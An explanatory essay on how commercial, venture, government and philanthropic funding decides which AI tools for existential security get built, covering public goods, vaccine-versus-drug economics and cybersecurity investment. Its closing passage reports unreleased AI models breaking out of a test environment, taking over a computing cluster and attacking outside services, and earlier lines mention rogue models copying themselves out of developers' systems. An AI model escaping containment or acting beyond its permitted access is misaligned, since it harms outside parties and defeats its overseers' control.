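# How commercial demand decides which AI tools for existential security get built

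## What are AI tools for existential security, and who can pay for them?

AI tools for existential security are applications of AI meant to lower the risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The dangers include engineered pandemics, wars between major powers and AI systems that escape human control. Some tools find weaknesses in computer networks, some forecast political or technological events, and some could check whether a country is keeping to a treaty.

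Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe this category of tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that rapid AI progress is the largest source of existential risk but could also provide some of the means of dealing with it. They propose speeding up particular applications instead of waiting for them to appear. Even a few months could matter if a protective capability then arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. For example, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA does most good if it is in place before AI can help an amateur design a virus.

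Money may soon be the main thing needed to speed up the development of an AI application. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI systems take over research and development, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. If that is right, which tools exist in a few years will depend more on who is willing to pay for them than on who knows how to build them.

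### Three clusters of tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three clusters, which follow the steps of dealing with any large danger: seeing it, agreeing on what to do, and doing it.

Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or what is likely to happen. A later series, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes nineteen technologies of this general kind that near-term AI might support. One is "ambient superforecasting". A user would type in a question, as with a search engine, and get back a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events. A government could ask how likely a rival is to reach some technical milestone by next year. If several governments trusted the same forecasting tool, their expectations might move closer together.

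Within this cluster, it matters who benefits from a tool. The same series includes automated briefings, which gather the facts one person needs for one decision, and reliability tracking, which would show how well a speaker's past statements on a topic have held up and attach a warning to speakers with bad records. A briefing benefits the person who ordered it, while reliability tracking would benefit everyone who reads or listens, including people who have never heard of it, if it makes speakers more careful. A collective epistemic tool is one that, like reliability tracking, benefits a whole public.

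Coordination tools help parties negotiate agreements or check that they are kept. Forethought sketches a form of automated negotiation in which an AI system bargains for each side, and a neutral system that both sides trust looks for a deal using what each side tells it in confidence. For example, two AI companies might both prefer slowing down to racing, but neither wants to be the first to reveal the terms it would accept. The neutral system could find terms that both would accept without exposing either company's position.

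One kind of coordination tool, the deliberation tool, helps a large group discuss a question and find common ground, for example by sorting thousands of comments into points of agreement and dispute. Another, verification technology, lets one party check that another is keeping a promise, such as a limit on how it uses its AI chips, without exposing the other's secrets. Forethought warns that better coordination could also help a small group take and hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion, since a threat works better when the person making it cannot back down.

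The third cluster, risk-targeted tools, deals with specific dangers. It includes information security, monitoring for new pathogens, and the automation of AI safety research. Information security is the most relevant example for the question of who can pay. An AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in a company's networks makes it harder to steal a powerful AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Fewer stolen copies means fewer actors with dangerous capabilities, and perhaps less reason to race. The same defences make it harder for a rogue model to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

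### Four sources of money

Whoever builds one of these tools has to pay engineers and rent computers. The money can come from customers, venture investors, governments or philanthropists, and each wants something different in return.

Customers want a product that is worth more to them than it costs. A bank can buy security software simply to lose less money to thieves, without caring about human extinction. Revenue from customers does not have to be repaid, and it tends to continue for as long as the product is useful. But it usually arrives only once there is something to sell, so the first version needs other funding.

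Venture investors fill that gap for some companies. They buy shares early and expect to sell them later for many times the price they paid. They sell at an "exit", when another company buys the firm or the firm lists on a stock exchange. Companies that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture funding, according to the yearbook of the National Venture Capital Association, the American industry's trade body (NVCA, 2026). Some investors are large technology companies, which may want more than a financial return because they can also be the young firm's customer, supplier and eventual buyer.

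Governments can pay for these tools as customers or as funders of research and development. An agency that buys a tool for its own use behaves much like any other customer, though its procedures are slower. An agency that funds research and development because the result would serve the public expects a stated public purpose, proper accounts and something that officials can defend to a legislature. A government does not need a profit, so it can in principle pay for things that no single buyer would. But it answers to its own citizens, and most of the people who would benefit from a lower risk of human extinction are foreigners or not yet born.

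Philanthropists do not expect their money back. They want evidence of progress towards a goal they have chosen, which need not be profitable, so they are the natural funders of a tool that has no buyer. Relying on them is risky for the builder, however, because a grant normally runs for a fixed period and its renewal depends on the donor's judgement and continued interest. Even a tool with many satisfied users can close when the foundation funding it changes its priorities.

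AI companies fit this scheme imperfectly. They can build a tool with their own staff and computing power, and Forethought counts persuading their leaders to do so as one way to speed things up. But their money comes from customers and investors, whose expectations limit how much a company can give away.

### The arithmetic of a venture fund

Venture capital needs a closer look than the other three because its rules exclude many useful products for reasons unrelated to their quality.

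A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years. Most of the money comes from pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families and similar investors, and the managers choose the companies. In the standard arrangement that NVCA describes, the managers take about 2% of the committed money each year as a fee, plus 20% of the profits above an agreed minimum return. In NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, of which the managers keep about $40 million and the investors get $260 million. Even with the money tripled, investors who paid in everything on the first day and waited ten years would earn only about 10% a year, which pension savers could reasonably ask for when locking money away that long.

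Most of the companies fail. PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford reports in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) that around 80% of venture investments return no more than the original stake, while fewer than 5% return at least twenty times the stake. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $4 million into each of 25 companies and its results follow this pattern. The average returns for the middle and bottom groups below are assumptions, and fees are left out.

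| Outcome | Companies | Invested | Average multiple | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, or money back at best | 20 | $80 million | 0.5 | $40 million |
| Moderate success | 4 | $16 million | 3 | $48 million |
| Large success | 1 | $4 million | 20 | $80 million |
| Whole fund | 25 | $100 million | 1.7 | $168 million |

Even with one investment that multiplied twentyfold, the fund falls well short of $300 million. To reach that total with the other 24 results unchanged, the fund would need its best company to return $212 million, or 53 times the stake.

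For a fund's $4 million stake in a typical young company to become worth $212 million, the company would have to grow to about $2.1 billion. The median young company raising its first substantial round in 2025 was valued at $16 million before the new money came in, according to NVCA, so $4 million would buy a fifth of it. Later rounds create new shares and shrink that fifth. In NVCA's illustration, a founder's holding falls from 70% after the first round to 35% two rounds later. If the fund's stake shrinks in the same proportion, it ends up with a tenth of the company.

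Suppose a company sells software that helps diplomats draft and compare treaty terms, and every possible customer, a hundred foreign ministries and international bodies, pays $50,000 a year for it. The company earns $5 million a year. If a buyer pays ten times annual revenue, the company sells for $50 million, and a fund that still held its original fifth would receive $10 million, two and a half times its money. But if a fund backed 25 such companies and the usual four-fifths failed, it would collect $50 million from the five successes and $40 million from the 20 failures, losing a tenth of its investors' money. Because failure is so common, each company needs at least a chance of growing large enough to pay for all the others, and a company whose market is limited to $5 million a year doesn't have one, however well it is run.

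This is why investors ask about the size of the market before investing, along with the team, the technology and the first signs of demand. The threshold also rises with the size of the fund. A $10 million payout is 1% of a $1 billion fund. Funds larger than $1 billion had taken almost 72% of the venture capital raised by the middle of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Fortune's *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture* (2026).

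A small-market tool can still survive on its sales if somebody pays for the first version and the builder has not promised investors a billion-dollar outcome. NVCA quotes the founder and investor Rohit Mittal on what he thinks usually happens to venture-backed companies: they raise $3–4 million, build a real product, reach $300,000–500,000 in yearly subscription revenue, and then the investors lose interest. By that stage the investors have a right to get their money back first if the company is sold, so the founders can neither raise more money nor keep much from a sale. "These aren't bad businesses, they're just wrong cap tables," Mittal says. A cap table lists who owns what share of a company.

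### When value does not turn into revenue

The treaty software had a small market, but it might be enormously valuable to the world if it helped prevent one war. Economists have several terms for the ways a product's value can differ from the money it earns.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product. It depends on what the buyer can afford as well as what the buyer gains, and it can be far below what the product is worth to society. For example, a very poor family may be able to spend only a dollar or two on a mosquito net that could save a child's life.

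A public good is something that people can use without paying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is a familiar example, because a street lamp helps everyone who passes, and each passer-by leaves just as much light for the rest. A published fact-check is also a public good once anyone can read and repeat it.

A positive externality is a benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. For example, a flu vaccination protects the person who gets it and also colleagues who would have caught the flu from them. Products with paying customers can have positive externalities too, so a profitable tool can be worth much more to the world than it earns in sales. Security software is an example when it prevents the theft of a dangerous AI model.

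Appropriability is the share of a product's total benefit that its maker can collect as revenue. A chef who invents a popular dish, for example, earns nothing from other restaurants that copy the recipe. If a tool produces $100 million in benefits and its maker takes in $2 million, appropriability is 2%. An investor judges the tool by the $2 million, while a philanthropist or public agency can consider the full $100 million. Someone has to estimate that total, though, and for tools that reduce extinction risk, any such estimate is very uncertain.

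Funders who want to make up the difference can pay before the work or after it. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for development whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding, such as a prize or a promise to buy, pays only for a result. This shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the builder, who must find the money to cover development in the meantime.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect market forces to produce many valuable applications soon after they become feasible, but they allow that the market has gaps. Those gaps are likely to be where buyers would keep little of the benefit themselves. A company that buys protection for its own network keeps much of the benefit, and many companies need such protection, so a security tool can offer both the revenue and the large market that venture investors look for. The benefit of a better-informed public, or of a treaty that holds, is spread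 over millions of people who won't be charged for it. The claim to test is therefore that security tools have customers, while tools for shared knowledge, coordination and deliberation depend on donors.

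## Why can a tool that benefits everyone fail to find a buyer?

A company normally builds a tool only if it expects the tool to earn more than it costs. Suppose a tool produces a total benefit of B per year and costs C per year. The world is better off with the tool whenever B is larger than C. But the company collects only a share s of the benefit, called the tool's appropriability, so its revenue is s × B. If B is larger than C but s × B is not, the tool is worth having, yet no company can make money from it.

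### Two tools with equal benefits

In a hypothetical example, a scanner that finds weaknesses in company networks saves each of 200 firms $500,000 a year. A public claim-checker that tells readers whether statements in the news are true is worth $2 a year to each of 50 million people. The scanner's maker charges each firm a fifth of its savings. The claim-checker's maker asks readers for $2, and one in 200 pays.

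| | Network scanner | Public claim-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | 200 firms | 50 million readers |
| Benefit to each, per year | $500,000 | $2 |
| Total benefit | $100 million | $100 million |
| Revenue | $20 million | $500,000 |
| Share collected | 20% | 0.5% |
| Running cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Profit or loss | $15 million profit | $4.5 million loss |

The scanner's maker can turn away firms that do not pay, so a firm must either spend $100,000 or lose $500,000. Readers of the claim-checker can see its verdicts whether or not they pay. A paywall might persuade some more of them to pay, but those who still did not would lose the benefit, even though serving one more reader costs almost nothing. If the paywall persuaded nobody new, the tool would help 250,000 people instead of 50 million.

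To break even, each tool has to bring in revenue equal to 5% of the benefit it produces, and the claim-checker brings in only 0.5%. Making it better would not help much. If every reader gained $20 instead of $2, and the same one in 200 paid the full $20, the tool would produce $1 billion of benefit a year and only just cover its costs.

The share also affects the order in which companies build things. A company with enough engineers for one project would choose the scanner even if the claim-checker made a small profit. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, introduces a set of project proposals from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It argues more generally that technological progress does not solve the most important problems first, partly because markets tend to undersupply public goods. Its examples include AI that repeats scientific studies to check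 their results, and research into medical treatments that nobody can patent. It adds that companies have little incentive to address some of the risks AI creates, since most of the harm would fall on the public.

The essay relies more on reasoning than on measurement, but it does estimate that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up around 2% of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. This funding is small compared with what companies spend on AI, but that doesn't prove a market failure unless we also know how much research would be worth paying for.

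### Why the share can be so small

Free riding is the most familiar cause. When people can enjoy a benefit without paying, many leave the paying to others. Three banks that need the same tool can agree to split the bill, but fifty million readers can't arrange that, and each knows that their own $2 will not decide whether the claim-checker survives.

Free riding can reduce sales even when a company sells its product one dose at a time. In *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?*, the economists Kremer and Snyder combined a model of a drug market with a standard epidemic model. They found that treatments bring in more revenue in the long run than vaccines, because vaccines do more to slow the spread of disease. Each vaccinated person lowers everyone else's risk of infection, which gives others less reason to buy the vaccine.

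Some of the people who benefit, such as future generations, cannot buy at all. Foreigners can pay in principle, but often not the price the maker prefers. Kremer and Snyder (2018), in *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux*, estimated worldwide demand for HIV drugs from each country's infection rate and income per head. They calculated that a monopolist charging one world price would earn the most by setting it so high that only about 4% of infected people bought the drug. This is close to what happened in 2003, before subsidies for poor countries became widespread.

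The estimate treats everyone in a country as having the same income and the same risk. Under that assumption, charging a different price in each country removes the problem, and a software company that sells accounts could do something similar. No pricing scheme can charge people who haven't been born yet. Government purchasing only partly solves the problem of benefits that go to foreigners. A country of 80 million people has about 1% of the world's population, so if a tool protects everyone alive equally and the government counts only the benefit to its own citizens, it will pay at most about 1% of what the tool is worth.

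A buyer must also be able to tell a good tool from a bad one. Suppose one forecasting service puts the chance of war between two countries at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. A customer learns almost nothing from a peaceful year about which service is better, because the first gave peace a 99% chance and the second gave it 97%. The customer could compare the services' records on everyday questions, but skill at those may not carry over to rare events. Buyers who can't tell which service is more accurate won't pay extra for accuracy, so a company that spends more on it can't recover the money. Even for search engines, which people can try many times a day, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) models the user's choice as depending partly on beliefs about quality and on inattention.

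Other tools are useless until many people have adopted them. A system that negotiates between two governments is worth nothing to the first government that installs it until the other does too. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked students in a European laboratory how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a month. The median answer was €536 for WhatsApp and €0.18 for Skype, although both carry messages and calls. Interviewed afterwards, the students said they relied on WhatsApp to organise their lives with family, friends and classmates. Students are an unusual group, and the figures would differ elsewhere, but they suggest that most of a communication tool's value can depend on who else uses it.

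The maker of such a tool has to give it away, or even pay people to use it, until enough of them have joined. Venture investors will finance that when they expect a very large paying market later, but treaty software has no such market.

Some buyers want knowledge only if their rivals lack it. A trading firm might pay $5 million a year for early warning of a naval blockade, because it could sell shares before the price fell. If every trader received the same warning, the price would fall at once and the firm would gain little. A forecasting company may therefore earn more by selling to a few customers who pay for exclusivity than by offering a service open to all, even though the open service would do more to stop governments from misjudging one another.

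Buyers have still less reason to pay for features that let other people check on them. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, gives the example of AI chips. Nvidia and other chip makers have strong incentives to make their chips faster, but much weaker ones to make them harder to smuggle into China or to add security features that would let someone verify compliance with export controls. A customer who paid for these features would get more oversight but no more computing power.

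Some tools are useful only against rare catastrophes. Consider a hypothetical company that owns $1 billion of assets and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and a purely self-interested company would pay no more than that for a tool that removed the danger. The tool's maker also cannot wait for the catastrophe and then charge the survivors. Makers of medical treatments can wait until people fall ill, which is one reason to compare their incentives with those of vaccine makers.

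### Vaccines, drugs and the timing of the sale

*Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) covers this comparison in more detail. Its first example has 100 people and a disease that does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. A company with a monopoly can develop either a vaccine or a drug, both of which would work perfectly and cost nothing to manufacture. The company knows how risk varies across the population but not each person's risk, so it must charge everyone the same price.

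If everyone has a 19% chance of catching the disease, the company takes in $1,900 from either product. It can sell the vaccine to all 100 people for $19 each, or wait and sell the drug for $100 each to the 19 expected to fall ill.

The vaccine earns less than the drug when some people are at higher risk than others. Suppose ten people are certain to catch the disease and the other 90 have a 10% chance. On average 19 people still fall ill, and the drug still earns $1,900. The vaccine earns only $1,000, whether the company charges $100 and sells to the ten high-risk people or charges $10 and sells to everyone. If the vaccine costs slightly more than $1,000 to develop and the drug slightly less than $1,900, the company chooses the drug, and society spends almost $900 more than it needed to. If the drug costs slightly more than $1,900, the company develops neither, even though the vaccine would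 prevent $1,900 of harm for little more than $1,000.

The drug's revenue advantage grows as the disease becomes rarer and the risk more uneven. With another 900 people who each have a 1% risk, the drug earns $900 more, but the vaccine still earns $1,000 whether the company charges $100, $10 or $1. Kremer and Snyder show that adding ever larger groups with ever smaller risks can make the vaccine's revenue an arbitrarily small fraction of the drug's.

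Human extinction would strike everyone at once, so this does not carry over to it directly. When everyone faces the same risk, the vaccine in the example earns as much as the drug. But people disagree widely about how likely extinction is, and what they will pay depends on their own estimate. If a few people were very worried and many were barely worried, the seller would face the same choice between a high price for a few and a low price for all.

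Kremer and Snyder estimated the size of this effect for HIV using a national health survey in which 4,479 American adults had reported their lifetime number of sexual partners. Assuming that the risk of HIV rises in proportion to that number, they calculated that a vaccine maker would earn 26% of what a drug maker would. The figure was 38% when they also let willingness to pay rise with income and used more detailed data on who is at risk. For HPV, a much more common infection, a vaccine would earn between 55% and 80% as much as a drug, depending on whether willingness to pay rises with income. These calculations assume a hypothetical market without insurers or subsidies and do not use sales data.

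Kremer and Snyder also looked at which products exist for 58 diseases that American health authorities track. Of these, 37% had a vaccine and 76% had a drug. They classified each disease by whether it mainly threatens an identifiable group, for instance because it spreads through sex or contact with animals. Diseases that do were 41 percentage points less likely to have a vaccine. For drugs the difference was 5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If companies simply stood to earn less from these diseases overall, they should have developed fewer drugs for them too.

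This is decent evidence, though the test was small and fairly crude. The contrast between vaccines and drugs was significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version, and at the 5% level after Kremer and Snyder controlled for the type of organism and other factors. It was not significant when they excluded sexually transmitted infections. Differences in scientific difficulty or government subsidies could also explain part of the pattern.

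*Vaccines* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises another objection to an early version of the work. It argues that drug companies compete more than the theory allows, so if a vaccine can make a profit, somebody will produce it even when a monopolist would prefer the drug. This is a good answer when both products would be profitable. It does not help when a product's revenue would be below its cost, as with the claim-checker, because a second company would face the same unwilling customers.

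Sellers of preventive products don't always collect a smaller share of the benefit than sellers of treatments. Kremer and Snyder estimated that, worldwide, a vaccine maker could collect 44% of the total benefit of eliminating HIV, against 38% for a drug maker. Their theory allows for this result when the people at highest risk tend to be poor. A rich person at low risk and a poor person at high risk may be willing to pay similar amounts for a vaccine, which makes it easier to find a price that suits both. A seller with a single price has difficulty when willingness to pay is spread unevenly, so preventive products are at a disadvantage only when they make it more uneven.

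### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies that introduce new technology keep about 2% of the gain from it, and consumers get the rest. He used economy-wide figures on productivity and profits in American business over the second half of the twentieth century. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite his estimate as 2.2%.

Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, so it cannot show which inventions companies passed over. It also measures profit, whereas the two-tool example uses shares of revenue. Measured by profit, the scanner's maker keeps $15 million out of $100 million, about seven times the average. The low average is also evidence against any simple claim that companies stop inventing when they capture little of the benefit. American companies kept inventing throughout the period despite capturing so little, because a small share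 of a very large benefit can still be a lot of money.

AI chatbots are a current example. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Consumers around the world paid about $14.2 billion for generative AI in 2025.

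The $172 billion is uncertain. The offers were hypothetical, and the median user would have accepted about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. On the other hand, 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation ignores anything they would have wanted beyond that. The comparison also sets American benefits against worldwide revenue and leaves out sales to businesses. An earlier estimate covers the United States on both sides. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the benefit to American users in 2024 at $97 billion and the American revenue of four leading companies at roughly $7 billion. By July 2026 the yearly benefit had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

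Chatbot makers collect only a small fraction of the value that their users report, but companies still compete fiercely to build chatbots. A quarter of the users in the March survey had a paid subscription, compared with the one in 200 who pays for the hypothetical claim-checker. Collecting a low share of the value deters companies only if the total benefit is too small to make up for it, or if the share is close to zero.

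### Free services that advertising pays for

Search engines are harder to reconcile with the argument because they are public goods that companies have supplied for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in 2017 the median American would have wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. The offers in that survey were also hypothetical, but search would still be one of the most valuable free services even if the true figure were much lower.

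Search companies charge advertisers instead of users, and advertisers pay mostly to reach people who are about to buy something, so ads on searches for hotels and insurance pay for searches about history and grammar. *How Does Google Make Money*, a reprint of the plaintiffs' filing in the American antitrust case against Google, cites an internal document from January 2020 to report that about 80% of searches showed no ads. In testimony included in a further extract, *U.S. v Google Antitrust Trial*, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, agreed that Google answers questions with no commercial value in the hope that the same person will later ask one that has commercial value.

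Advertising might also keep the claim-checker running without paying readers. It loses $4.5 million a year and has 50 million readers, so advertising would need to bring in only nine cents per reader a year to cover the loss.

But the nine cents depend on people visiting the claim-checker's own pages. If a newspaper or chatbot repeats its verdicts, the public still benefits, but the advertising money goes elsewhere. People checking a politician's statement are also rarely shopping. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, testified that political searches do become commercially valuable before an election, but the advertisers most interested in the claim-checker's readers might then be the campaigns whose statements it was judging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a free service's advertising revenue need not track its benefit to users. Treaty software cannot be funded by advertising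 at all, since a few hundred diplomats are too small an audience.

Commercial demand sometimes produces public benefits by accident. Fist and colleagues give two examples. Google worked on language understanding to improve its search results and sell more advertisements, and this work led to the transformer, the design behind almost all leading AI models. The chips that train those models descend from chips for video games. But nobody chose when these benefits would arrive, and a defensive tool is of little use if it arrives after the danger.

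A search or chatbot company could also add claim-checking to a service that already makes money. By Varian's reasoning, reliable answers to questions that earn the company nothing may bring people back when they want to buy something. The claim-checker would only need to keep enough users from leaving, not cover its own $5 million cost. A tool that would bankrupt an independent maker could therefore still be worth building for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

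## Why do security tools find customers and investors, and which ones do not?

The hypothetical network scanner resembles products that investors now compete to fund. *Billions Back in Play* (2026), an annual count by the recruitment firm Pinpoint Search Group, reports that cybersecurity companies raised $13.97 billion in 392 rounds in 2025, up from $9.5 billion in 304 rounds in 2024. *So Far, 2026 Is A Solid Year For Cybersecurity Startup Funding* (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at $10.6 billion, but it uses Crunchbase data, which also counts privacy companies, so comparing that total with Pinpoint's doesn't show how fast the sector is growing.

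The biggest rounds of late 2026 went to companies that sell to large organisations. Cyera, which helps companies find their most sensitive records and see who can reach them, raised $600 million in June at a valuation of $12 billion. Goldman Sachs added $400 million in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*). Armadin, whose AI agents probe a network as hackers would, announced a $255.5 million round on 1 October (Business Standard, 2026, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*).

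*Cyber bonanza* (Riley, 2026) describes two more companies that announced funding rounds on 3 December. Aikido, which finds and repairs flaws in its customers' software, raised $370 million at a $4 billion valuation, up from $1 billion in January. Method, which lets large companies and government agencies attack their own networks to test them, raised $140 million at a $1.4 billion valuation.

The $100 million venture fund in the earlier example needed its best company to be worth about $2.1 billion. Cyera, Aikido and Armadin have all passed that valuation, and Aikido took about four years. Their investors have not yet turned these valuations into cash, and many security companies never come close to them. But a fund can reasonably hope that a new security company will grow this large, which it could not hope for from a company selling treaty software.

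Money is less plentiful for the youngest companies. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports figures from the investment firm DataTribe for the American market in the third quarter of 2026. The number of seed deals, usually a young company's first money from venture funds, fell slightly in cybersecurity for the second quarter in a row, while across all industries it reached its highest level in about three years. DataTribe says the fall in cybersecurity may be ordinary variation.

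AI security accounted for more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals. According to Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, 62 seed and Series A rounds (the stage after seed) raised $1.16 billion in the quarter (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). Cyera's September round alone raised a third as much as all 62 combined.

Most of the AI security companies in DataTribe's count protect AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a company's systems with little supervision. Cyera's newer products, for example, list the agents that can reach a company's data, flag those with more access than they need and block risky actions. Companies buy these products to protect their data, but similar controls might also help an AI developer contain a rogue model.

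### Why companies pay for security

Like the buyer of the hypothetical scanner, the buyer of a real security tool avoids a loss of its own. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal for rewriting vulnerable software, assumes that an incident in which attackers exploit a flaw costs $4.8 million on average. A tool that lowers a company's yearly chance of such an incident by five percentage points saves the company an average of $240,000 a year, so it is well worth buying at $100,000.

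The buyer usually also has a budget for this purpose. Care, who helped define the fraud detection market at the research firm Gartner, recalls that fraud began as a problem shared by the payments, risk and IT departments, none of which had a budget for it. He advises founders to show investors a buyer with a budget line and a measurable result, such as lower losses, fewer analyst hours or a closed audit finding.

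An audit finding is an inspector's written note that some protection is missing. A regulator can order a bank to fix the problem, an insurer can ask about it before covering losses from cyberattacks, and a large customer can refuse to share data until a supplier fixes it. This pressure can make companies pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. A payroll firm may lose little directly if thieves steal the salary records of its clients' staff, but it loses the clients if it fails their checks. It is hard to say how much security spending comes from such pressure, because a purchase that satisfies an auditor also reduces the buyer's own losses.

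Attackers have become faster too. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who needed nine hours to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. The experts Axios interviewed expect AI to make software much safer in the long run, but they expect attackers to benefit first, over the next two to three years.

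### What Claude Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

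Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but it warned that similar abilities would soon spread. Any company that believed the warning had reason to strengthen its defences quickly.

It is harder to show that the announcement raised spending. Security funding was $4.4 billion in the second quarter, when Anthropic made the announcement, around 30% less than in the first quarter, according to Crunchbase. It then rose by about 50% in the third quarter, according to Zorz's interview with Care, which appears to use a different count. Investment deals can take months to arrange, so a delayed effect is plausible, but a few very large rounds can also move a quarterly total. Aikido's revenue is more direct evidence of customer demand. It grew fivefold between January and December, though some of that growth may have come before April.

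Some established security companies may lose from the same change. ARY News' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* mentions sharp falls in the shares of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, two of the largest vendors. It adds that people at the industry's main conference in San Francisco were asking whether conventional security tools were still good enough. Companies can now buy some security directly from an AI developer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Business customers pay only for the computing a scan uses.

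### Open-source code

A company that buys a scanner wants to protect its own network, but much of the software on that network comes from elsewhere. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal for a national cybersecurity programme, cites an estimate that 70% of the code in commercial use derives from open-source libraries, which anyone may use and change for free. A criminal can make millions of dollars by exploiting one flaw in such a library. Repairing the flaw helps everyone who uses the library, so each user is tempted to leave the repair to others.

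Very few people maintain most widely used open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. A handful of volunteers maintained Log4j, a library in which researchers discovered a severe flaw in 2021. IFP reports that China, Iran and ransomware gangs used the flaw to break into important systems around the world, including American state government networks.

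The companies that use open-source code would be the natural payers for securing it, but nobody can charge them. Instead, volunteers give their time, and technology companies and philanthropists give fairly small sums. Alpha-Omega, a leading programme for securing open-source projects, had received only a few million dollars when IFP wrote its proposal in 2025.

Small sums can still help. With support from the philanthropist Craig Newmark, the nonprofit ISRG developed a safer version of sudo, a program that gives users administrator rights. According to ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026), this version became the default in the popular operating system Ubuntu in late 2025. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's promise to give $1.5 million over two years to the foundation behind the programming language Python. The foundation had withdrawn its application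 for a US government grant a few months earlier.

AI has given maintainers more work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic's project disclosed to them, or about 6%. Somebody has to confirm that each reported flaw is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Companies will pay for this work on their own products, but have much less reason to pay for it on code that their competitors also use.

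### Hospitals and utilities

Hospitals and water companies suffer directly from cyberattacks, but many have little money for protection. According to figures IFP cites, ransomware has affected clinical care at 61% of American hospitals and led to serious harm to patients at 17%. Critical security updates for hospital equipment take an average of 491 days to install. A single administrator or a small team often defends the whole organisation. IFP argues that security start-ups neglect these defenders because they are scattered and short of money, while one Fortune 500 company buys many licences at once.

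Even a utility with a larger budget would have reason to spend too little on security. If an attack cuts off a town's water for three days, the utility loses some revenue and pays for repairs, but households, schools and factories bear most of the harm. Customers would have to pay higher bills, or a government would have to contribute, for the utility to buy as much protection as the whole town needs. Most of these organisations now pay for security out of their ordinary budgets. Some tools are free, including ones from a government prize contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* called a lifeline for critical infrastructure.

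### Model weights and DNA orders

AI companies have money and a commercial reason to protect their model weights from theft. But security that can stop a foreign intelligence service may cost a company more than it saves. Suppose extra security costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business, the security is worth only $200 million a year to it. If the stolen model would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, the security is worth $2.2 billion a year to the world. The company would need a subsidy or a legal requirement to justify buying the security.

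AI companies now pay for most of this protection themselves, but governments can offer them rewards other than money. When IFP published *Operation Patchlight* in August 2025, the American government was already using faster approval of data-centre sites to encourage better security at AI companies. A 2026 IFP report on automated AI research recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and test them in a government facility. Without an agreed standard, buyers can't easily tell whether a product would stop an attack by a state.

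Poor security at an AI company can also harm outsiders even when nobody steals anything. The same IFP report describes how, in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and took over a computing cluster. They then attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

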